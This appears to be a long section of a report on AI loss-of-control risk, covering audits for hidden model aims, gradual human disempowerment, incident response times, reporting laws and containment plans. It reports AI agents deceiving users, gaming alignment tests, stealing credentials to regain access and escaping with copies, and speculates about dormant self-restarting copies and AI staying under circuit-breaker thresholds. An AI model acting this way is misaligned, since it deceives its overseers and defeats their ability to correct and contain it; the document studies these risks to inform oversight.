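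This case met the timing condition because detection and mitigation came before release, when outside customers could not yet give the model any access. It was the easiest kind of success, because the model failed its tests. A model that hid its aims well would have scored well and been released in October.

A developer that finds a problem this way has to fix it without just teaching the next model to pass its tests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to game the companies' alignment tests. Keeping some tests out of training would help, provided that nobody uses their results to choose between training methods. Otherwise the developer selects models that pass those tests too.

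Users also notice misbehaviour. For *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched posts on the social network X and found nearly 700 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 in which AI systems appeared to deceive people or evade instructions. The monthly number rose about fivefold over that period, probably in part because more people were using agents.

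The collection shows that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories. It is weak evidence of stable hidden aims, because a chatbot that lies about having finished a task may only be imitating success. It also includes only what users noticed, understood and chose to post, so the most skilful deception would be missing. Professional testers have a milder form of the same problem. AISI's monitor may miss some attempts to cheat during tests, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

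### Do current models have hidden aims?

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its own models slightly higher in 2026 than in 2025. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low instead of very low. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

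The August Risk Report argues separately about two kinds of hidden misalignment: pervasive, which affects a model's behaviour in general, and context-dependent, which appears only in certain situations. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" to exist undetected, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models in question, and its audit results. It considers each argument weaker on its own than the overall conclusion, so the conclusion depends on the arguments being at least partly independent. All four would fail together if models had learned to hide their aims from Anthropic's methods in general.

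Anthropic claims that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to stop a catastrophe caused by undetected pervasive misalignment, so if a model had harmful aims all the time, Anthropic would rely mainly on having noticed this before deployment. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes, and that harmful abilities or inclinations could change suddenly as models grow.

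Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

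The review was fairly light and was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. An outside team that reads a company's own account is even further from the evidence than the audit team that could only talk to the model it was auditing, so the outside team's agreement adds less than an independent audit would.

Limited capability is also only temporarily reassuring. The review came out on October 20, between Anthropic's releases of Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists growth in capability while a safety argument is still in force as one of three timing problems in overseeing a coding agent. It also notes that developers don't give their full safety case to companies that buy access to a model. These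 customers would find out that the argument had expired only if the developer told them.

People who doubt that current models have stable hidden aims can point to how badly the models hide their actions. Rein observes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing an assigned task in a harmful way, rather than a secret plan that persisted across tasks. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as severe as the four it knew of.

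But each of these observations would look much the same if some models did have well-hidden aims. Incidents come to light because a model left evidence, so we can learn little from them about models that leave none. Anthropic's search began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and would have missed a subtle flaw in code. Claude also did the second round of review, and a reviewer from the same model family may have the same aims or blind spots. Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment, called the science of detecting such behaviour "young" in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). Almost two years later, Cotra still found no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

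How reassuring a clean audit should be depends on the share c of hidden aims that the audit would catch. If someone thinks beforehand that a model has a hidden aim with probability h, the probability after a clean audit is

h(1 − c)/(1 − hc)

Suppose the probability h that a model has a hidden harmful aim is 5% before an audit. A clean result lowers it to about 0.3% if the audit catches 95% of hidden aims, to 2.6% if it catches half, and only to 4.5% if it catches a tenth. Much of the disagreement is therefore about this catch rate, c, which nobody knows for the strongest models of late 2026.

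Researchers could estimate c by repeating the 2025 audit experiment with current models and many different planted aims. They would include some models with no planted aim, so that the auditors don't know whether there is anything to find. To show with 95% confidence that audits catch at least 90% of planted aims, the auditors would have to find 29 in a row. The estimate would apply only to aims that researchers know how to plant.

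## Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control to AI systems that have no hidden aims and do what their users ask. Companies, governments and families might each hand more decisions to AI because it is faster or cheaper, until people can no longer take those decisions back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could permanently end humanity's influence over its own future and could plausibly lead to extinction. The argument does not depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems.

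Gradual loss of human influence would probably take years or decades, which leaves much more time to respond than a cyberattack or an epidemic does. However, recognising and correcting the problem may also take decades, so the loss could still become irreversible first.

### Why institutions serve people

People keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with their wishes partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less visible influence that matters at least as much, because these systems can't work without them. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. An idea needs people to repeat it, so ideas that ruin the communities that hold them tend to die out.

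If AI can do the work, the need for human workers weakens, and so do the deliberate methods people use to exert influence. A strike, for example, has little force when the employer can replace the strikers overnight.

Evidence for the argument about states comes from countries that rely on oil or similar income. Their governments depend less on taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this leaves them freer to ignore their citizens. Governments in South Korea and Taiwan instead invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. But oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive when a government comes to depend less on its taxpayers.

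Competition could push people to hand decisions to AI even if nobody wants humans to lose influence. A company that has a person check every AI decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a rival's automated army.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may grow richer while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The point of no return, T_H, could easily fall in the relative stage, when most people are still comfortable. In a simplified economic model the researchers present, wages first rise as AI spreads and then collapse before automation is complete, so wages would be a misleading warning sign at first.

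### How losses in one system spread to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the routes by which a healthy state might restrain a harmful economy, or public opinion might restrain the state, can also carry harmful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to sway both governments and public attitudes.

A remedy in one area can also weaken people's influence in another. If AI takes over most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, a state that gains the power to suppress AI-made propaganda also gains power over what its citizens can read.

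Some researchers describe a disempowerment spiral, in which a threat damages the ability to respond to it. HIV does this in the body by destroying cells that the immune system needs to fight infections. A society needs to understand a problem, coordinate a response and carry it out, and heavy reliance on AI could weaken any of these abilities. The spiral can become irreversible well before people have lost all their influence.

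Gradual loss of human influence could also make other threats worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that several AI-related harms could interact and together cause a catastrophe that none would have caused alone. For example, a health authority that had replaced most of its epidemiologists with AI might take longer to recognise an epidemic if a cyberattack disabled the AI. Both T_D and M would increase even though the pathogen was the same.

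### Why recognition comes late

The first traces of gradual disempowerment appear early and publicly in employment statistics, company reports and court records. Detection is harder because many companies and governments would have to agree that the trend is dangerous, since none of them can reverse a worldwide trend alone. Until they agree, each can reasonably point to a harmless explanation, which will often be correct.

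*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. It lists lagging indicators among the reasons people may not notice they are losing control. Under this definition, disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI system gains it. Investigators who looked only for an AI seizing power would miss such a case.

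### Labour's share of income

If AI replaces workers, a smaller share of income should go to wages. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share can fall without workers earning less if profits grow faster than pay.

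The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a different measure, which includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that this measure fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Much of the decline came before companies could have replaced many workers with modern AI. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) attributes the decline to automation, globalisation and weaker unions.

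The single-quarter drop of 0.9 percentage points may be less significant than it looks, because profits swing a lot from quarter to quarter. Profits rose by $401 billion in the second quarter after rising by $74 billion in the first. An investment boom can also raise some companies' profits for a few years without replacing any workers. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had so far caused "relatively little displacement" of workers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

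If labour's share kept falling at its average pace since 2000, about 0.4 points a year, it would take some 125 years to reach zero. The figures therefore support an urgent warning only if AI is about to make the decline much faster. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and other capital. A fall in labour's share mainly in industries where AI had taken over the work would be much stronger evidence than the national figure.

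Even then, people might keep their incomes through shares, pensions or government payments, but it is less clear whether they would keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Decisions without human review

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures would measure the problem more directly than income statistics, but high figures wouldn't necessarily mean that people had lost influence. For example, nobody reviews every email that a spam filter deletes, and this hardly reduces anyone's control over their life. Similarly, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, suggests that programmers who have AI write all their code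 may be able to do more of what they want than before.

A high rate of human review can be equally misleading. Suppose an official at a benefits office approves 99% of an AI system's recommendations. The system may be right 99% of the time, or the official may have stopped reading them. The post proposes testing overseers with cases they should flag. If the office mixed 40 faulty recommendations into the official's normal work, a careful reader would catch most of them, while someone who approves everything would catch none.

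One reply to the post points out that such a test mostly catches the kinds of failure testers expect. The test would also miss cases where an official notices an error but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or where the official's department takes months to fix it.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may forget how to do the work themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that this need not disempower them. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation. The loss matters when people need the skill to perceive the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. For example, a finance minister whose staff can't read a budget without AI will not know when the AI has misread it.

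A fall in test scores doesn't prove that people have lost the ability to do essential tasks. They may have stopped practising an obsolete skill and learned a more useful one, or the people taking the test may have changed. A better test would be to have staff work without AI for a week and record which essential tasks they could still do.

Skill loss can also take a long time to become visible. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, even before it can. According to Reuters, Barr sees signs that AI may already be replacing workers, especially younger and less experienced ones, in some sectors. If a profession stopped hiring beginners in 2026, the number of people with at least ten years' experience would not be affected until 2036. The profession would then need another ten years to replace the missing group.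 A fall in junior hiring therefore appears much earlier than a shortage of experts, but a weak economy can also cause junior hiring to fall.

### What 1.5 million conversations revealed

Sharma and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or that their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. Conversations rarely reveal what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

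Severe potential to distort users' beliefs was the most common severe category, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that they were being persecuted. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software.

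Signs of actual harm were rarer. The researchers found that users acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and apparently acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

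Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This trend comes from a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, so a change in who gave ratings could explain it. Users may also have come to trust AI more and brought it more personal problems. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the study could not establish whether they caused it.

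Claude itself classified the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could have chosen "moderate" where a person would have chosen "severe". This makes the exact rates less certain.

Users gave the potentially disempowering conversations more approval than average. A company that used customer satisfaction to detect this problem would therefore see higher scores for the conversations it was trying to find, and training models to win approval could make the problem worse. The study covers only individuals, so it can't show whether a government or an economy is becoming less responsive to people, which is the larger claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

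### Tipping points and slow recovery

A gradual change can have a sudden effect if it pushes a system past a tipping point, beyond which the system moves to a different stable state. Suppose budget cuts gradually shrink a planning department that needs experienced staff to train newcomers. While it has 50 experienced planners, it can replace those who retire. Once only five are left, nobody has time to train anyone, and the department keeps shrinking even if its budget is restored.

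Researchers who study sudden shifts in nature look for a warning sign called critical slowing down. Global Tipping Points (2023) explains it by comparing a system to a ball in a bowl. When the bowl is steep, the ball rolls back quickly after a push. As the system approaches a tipping point, the bowl becomes shallower and the ball takes longer to return. Successive measurements of the system then become more alike, because the effects of earlier disturbances have not yet faded.

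In the simplest model, a disturbance fades at a constant rate k per year while new random disturbances keep arriving. The correlation between successive annual readings is then

e^(−k)

The next table shows how the correlation changes as recovery slows from a rate of 1 a year, where the correlation is 0.37, and roughly how long a statistician would need to confirm the change. In the last column, a change counts as confirmed when the correlations in equally long records from before and after it differ by at least two standard errors.

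| Recovery rate after the change | Typical recovery time | Correlation | Years of readings needed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 2 years | 0.61 | 105 each |
| 0.2 a year | 5 years | 0.82 | 24 each |
| 0.1 a year | 10 years | 0.90 | 15 each |

A tenfold slowdown is thus detectable after about 15 years, if the system stays near the tipping point throughout without crossing it. A twofold slowdown, which would give a more useful early warning, takes a century to confirm. Monthly readings would reduce that only to about 50 years at best, because they record the same few disturbances in more detail.

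The signal can also fail to appear. It requires pressure on the system to grow slowly enough for the system to stay close to balance, and AI may change faster than institutions can adjust. A random shock, such as a war or a financial crisis, can tip a weakened system early. A steady trend, such as the years-long fall in labour's share of income, can cause a false alarm because it makes successive readings similar even if the system recovers from disturbances as quickly as ever.

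### A model of the years until irreversibility

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate T_H directly. Sahoo imagines governments that rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people at most mental work. These governments direct their attention and money to visible crises and neglect prevention. Their experts leave, which makes it harder to question the AI's recommendations, so the governments delegate even more.

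The model tracks human capacity C, the ability of institutions to contest and change what the AI recommends. From one year to the next,

new C = old C × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. The loss from delegation, δ, is 8% a year in the main scenario. The loss from disuse, α, is 9% and applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo concludes that capacity falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years with slower losses and 8 to 12 years with faster losses.

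Where that point lies matters as much as the rates, but Sahoo never gives its value. The table shows how long capacity would take to fall to each of three possible thresholds if governments delegated every decision and never used their own capacity.

| Combined loss per year | Half left | A fifth left | A twentieth left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (slow scenario) | 14 years | 31 years | 58 years |
| 17% (main scenario) | 4 years | 9 years | 16 years |
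| 30% (fast scenario) | 2 years | 5 years | 8 years |

With a range from 2 to 58 years, the model can't tell a government how soon it has to act.

The evidence for the loss rates is also weak. Sahoo cites studies in which people lost 10% to 15% of their ability to correct an AI's decisions per month, but treats this as the loss per year. At those monthly rates, people would lose 72% to 86% in a year. For another monthly rate, Sahoo cites a paper whose title begins "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", which provides little evidence that professional skills decay over months.

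Sahoo checks the model against US federal spending on prevention, which by the paper's classification fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The paper describes the first figure as about 86% of all federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the true share was nearer 5%. Even if the decline is real, Congress may simply have changed its priorities.

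Sahoo reports as a robust finding that all three scenarios have a point of no return. But the equation only allows capacity to stay constant or fall, so it excludes recovery through hiring experts, retraining staff or taking back decisions. Sahoo acknowledges other limits, including uncertain rates, evidence from only one country and the assumption that institutions change smoothly.

The model is still useful for stating the argument precisely. Suppose T_H really were 18 years, and passing new laws and training enough experts took eight. People would have to recognise the problem within ten years. If they waited for 15 years of readings to confirm critical slowing down, the margin would be 18 − (15 + 8), or minus five years.

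### Whether people would correct course

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička considers this implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology. Countries also adopt technology at different speeds, so a trend may split or reverse.

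People may even react before the harm arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could set off a sudden social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". If so, T_D could be much shorter than the statistical indicators suggest.

According to Reuters, the US midterm elections of November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI build-out. This is some evidence that the public will not stay passive, though voters who object to the build-out may not object when a ministry or an employer automates its decisions.

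Societies have also corrected some harms slowly but successfully. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. Since then, the share of American adults who smoke has fallen by more than two-thirds, despite the tobacco industry's influence. Millions of people died during the decades this took, but the doctors, courts and voters who brought it about never lost their power to act.

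Kulveit and colleagues' main reply is that gradual disempowerment may damage this power itself. The tobacco industry could mislead voters, but it couldn't make the government independent of them. They also expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that automate, so the gains from a successful protest in one country may not last. Opposition could speed up the process if a frightened government responded with AI surveillance. A slow decline may also never produce the shock that usually prompts governments to act (for warning shots, see "How quickly companies and governments can respond").

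Jedlička's criticism is a convincing objection to forecasts that treat the decline as inevitable, but it doesn't show that opposition would come in time. People would have to object while they can still do without the AI, and it is hard to judge whether they can until somebody tries. Attempts to take decisions back from AI would therefore be especially informative. If a city needed six months to return its benefits decisions to human staff in 2027, and a similar city needed two years in 2030, M would have quadrupled, even though both attempts succeeded.

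## How quickly companies and governments can respond

Engineers can switch off a server within minutes, but mitigation time, M, is usually much longer because other people have to check, discuss and approve the step first. This could happen, for example, if an engineer at a cloud company concluded that an AI agent was copying itself between customers' servers.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
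| Verifying | A second engineer rules out a faulty alarm | 2 hours |
| Deciding | Managers compare a shutdown with milder measures | 3 hours |
| Gaining authority | Lawyers and an executive agree to cut off paying customers | 12 hours |
| Acting | Staff disconnect the servers | 1 hour |
| Confirming | Staff check that no copy is still running | 6 hours |

If the shutdown works, M is 18 hours, because the last step only confirms that it worked. If the shutdown fails, the company finds out after 24 hours and has to try again.

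Agreeing in advance who may disconnect the servers, and on what evidence, could save up to 15 hours, while disconnecting them twice as fast would save half an hour. If irreversible harm occurs at a constant rate, after an average of 24 hours, saving the full 15 hours would raise the chance of acting in time from 47% to 88%.

Confirming that every copy of a model has been shut down can take far longer than starting the shutdown. In July 2026, OpenAI began stopping its escaped agents within five and a half hours of the alert, but took ten days to find and shut down the last copy of the model.

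### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The California time limits below come from CounselStack's copy of the statute, the New York limits from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and the European limits from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

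| Rule | Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days from discovery | Critical safety incidents |
| California | 24 hours | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York | 72 hours from when the developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | Critical safety incidents |
| New York | 24 hours | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
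| EU code | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches |
| EU code | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

Agents took the first secrets from Hugging Face on July 11, and OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20. Counting from July 20, a 72-hour reporting deadline would have expired on July 23, 12 days after the theft, and a 15-day deadline on August 4, 24 days after it. If OpenAI had instead treated the alert of June 27 as a reportable incident, the 72-hour deadline would have expired on June 30, 11 days before the theft, and the 15-day deadline on July 12, one day after it.

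New York's wording makes an early start more likely, because a developer can't wait for certainty. But neither state sets a deadline for recognising an incident. A developer that misjudges an alarm, as OpenAI's staff did in June, may not realise it has anything to report.

Filing a report also doesn't stop the harm by itself. In both states, the office that receives the report must review it and may pass it to other parts of government, but the reporting provisions don't require the office to contain the incident or warn other companies. The public gets only an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Withholding the details protects trade secrets and avoids revealing flaws to attackers, but it also means that a company with the same flaw may not hear about it in time.

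The developer may not be able to stop its model either, even if it reports an incident on time. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly noted that a draft of SB 53 required only disclosure about the technical ability to shut a model down. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep that ability.

### When to act on an uncertain alarm

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss if nobody acts, and C the cost of stopping. If stopping prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when

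p × L > C

If stopping works only a share q of the time, the left side becomes p × q × L.

The probability p that an alarm is real is often much lower than the detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose one case in 10,000 is real, and the detector catches 99% of real cases but also raises an alarm in 1% of harmless ones. Among a million cases, it catches 99 of the 100 real ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

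It can be right to act on every alarm even when almost all of them are false. Suppose an AI agent handles payments, a real attack would cost $10 million, and shutting the agent down costs $20,000. If 1% of alarms are real, the expected loss from ignoring one is $100,000, five times the cost of a shutdown.

Checking first may be cheaper, but the harm can become permanent during the check. The table assumes that a check takes an hour and is always right, and that pausing for that hour costs $500.

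| Response to each alarm | Expected cost if harm takes 10 hours on average | Expected cost if harm takes 2 hours on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Shut down at once | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Check, then shut down if the alarm is real | $9,700 | $39,500 |
| Pause, check, then shut down if the alarm is real | $700 | $700 |

Checking first works better than an immediate shutdown against the slow harm, but worse against the fast one. A pause that causes little disruption is the best response in both cases, which is the reasoning behind OpenAI's new rule of pausing by default after a severe alert.

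At a million cases a day, checking 10,098 alarms for an hour each would occupy more than 1,200 people working eight-hour shifts, and many of them would soon stop reading carefully. A second detector with the same accuracy, applied only to the alarms from the first, would leave 198 alarms, about half of them real, and miss only one more attack. This works only if the two detectors make independent mistakes, and two monitors that read the same falsified transcript will probably both miss the attack.

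### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The rule above treats the choice as final. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this is a mistake when one option is irreversible and people expect to learn more. They were writing about whether to develop a natural area, but the reasoning also applies to publishing a model's weights.

Testing a model before publishing it can be worth the delay even when publishing now has a positive expected value. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model is safe and publishing it now would bring $300 million in benefits, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and publishing it would do $1 billion of damage. The expected value of publishing now is 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 1,000, or $40 million. Suppose also that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefits to $250 million. A developer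 who waits would publish only if the model is safe, so the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 250, or $200 million, which is $160 million more than publishing now.

The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what the tests reveal. If they revealed nothing, waiting would reduce the expected value from $40 million to zero. A pause therefore gains little if nobody uses it to investigate, as when OpenAI restarted its tests in July without understanding the agents' behaviour.

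Stopping can also have irreversible consequences. A patient may die while a hospital's systems are down, and a country that pauses AI development might lose a lead that it can't regain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a full stop partly for this reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also points to AI's benefits and believes that companies can build it safely if they slow down enough.

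In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) responds on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. The disagreement depends heavily on how long safety research will take. If it takes a year or two, an American lead might last for most of that time. Lifland expects the research to take many years, much longer than the lead would last, and so thinks racing would not provide enough time.

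Arrow and Fisher's argument can't settle that dispute, because both choices may be irreversible. It applies more clearly when a pause is short and has little downside. For example, stopping one test for an hour will rarely make a country lose its lead.

### Plans for containment

Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to accidental and adversarial losses of control. In an accident, AI systems may interact too fast for people to intervene, or people may come to depend on them too much. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally works against human control and adapts to what people do.

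For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that are automatic, installed in advance and easy to reset. Circuit breakers on American stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. For adversarial cases, people should escalate in steps, with more senior officials authorising each step, and keep every restriction in place until they verify that the danger is gone.

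Both kinds of response have three classes of severity.

| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, compulsory human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, controls on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international coordination |
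| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting of cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Circuit breakers are politically easier to introduce because power grids and nuclear plants already use similar devices, but they need careful design. China introduced one for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it within four days, after it closed the market early twice. Many traders had apparently rushed to sell before the halt. An AI system that has learned the threshold could likewise adjust its behavior to stay just below it. Gruetzemacher adds that a breaker should fail safe, so that tampering with it disconnects the systems.

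Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities move to a higher class when the damage is about as large as the damage that containment would cause. This keeps the response proportionate, but the response comes too late if authorities count only the damage already done. Suppose a self-copying AI has done $1 billion of damage, the total doubles every three days, and a shutdown would cost $100 billion. The damage would reach the threshold after about 20 days, when there might be 100 times as many copies to remove. Authorities should therefore compare the cost of containment with the damage they expect if they don't act, as in the stopping rule.

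Containment also has to last until somebody has removed the cause. An adversarial AI could hide dormant copies on household devices, with a program that reads the news and restarts them once restrictions ease. Gruetzemacher proposes that data centres restart in a limited "safe mode" while people look for such copies. Keeping some restrictions permanently would be the surest method, but extremely costly.

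The plan's main weakness is that it does not address detection and verification, although the right response depends on the type of incident. OpenAI's agents were pursuing an assigned test when they used a stolen key to regain administrator access, but this looks like resistance. Staff would reset the systems quickly if they treated the incident as an accident, but keep them locked if they treated it as adversarial. The problem is worse for Class 2 measures because they require very high confidence, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges may be hard to get quickly.

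Other plans focus on preparing for an emergency. In the 2025 RAND paper *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found that companies' safety frameworks handled escalation inconsistently. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

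A year earlier, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had proposed similar measures for the US government, including agreed triggers, regular drills, inspectors based inside AI companies and a hotline staffed by specialists. In one of the paper's scenarios, worried employees at an AI company don't know whom to contact. The OpenAI team that noticed forbidden internet access in May 2026 was in a similar position. In September 2026, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei.

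Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) recommends emergency plans, but it puts more weight on limiting where people use an AI system, which tools they give it and what they allow it to do. An agent that can read a power station's records but can't operate its switches gives staff more time to respond, because it has to gain further access before it can cause a blackout. However, the same agent also can't operate the switches to help during an ordinary fault at night.

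Zhang and colleagues' proposals for China build on a national system that divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They want developers to state in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards. They also propose having computing providers watch for AI systems that copy themselves, suspending access to dangerous models, and investigating failures without blaming individuals. They compare their approach more to fire-resistant building codes than to fire escapes, so they give much less detail on stopping an emergency in progress.

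Advance commitments help only if companies keep them. Zhang and colleagues report that twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company can't solve the problem alone.

### What exercises found

Exercises can show which part of M would take longest. In RAND's cyberattack exercise, a major obstacle was not knowing who was responsible. In CISA's staged attacks, one of the two organisations never responded.

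Governments can find weaknesses in their emergency plans and still not fix them before an emergency. In 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a months-long simulation of an influenza pandemic that began in China. Federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, and states struggled to get supplies. A draft report recorded these problems in October 2019. COVID-19 reached the United States about three months later, before officials had fixed most of them.

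Most exercises probably underestimate how long a real response would take. Participants have cleared their calendars and know something is about to happen, and nobody loses money when they order a shutdown. An unannounced drill on a weekend would give a better estimate of M, especially if it required staff to actually disconnect a system and confirm it had stopped.

### The order of June 12, 2026

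At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to disable both models for all users, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had done so by the time Bloomberg published *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), 24 hours after the order arrived.

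The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known software flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and users regained access by July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the intervening work with Anthropic as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). It was not clear which changes had persuaded officials (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

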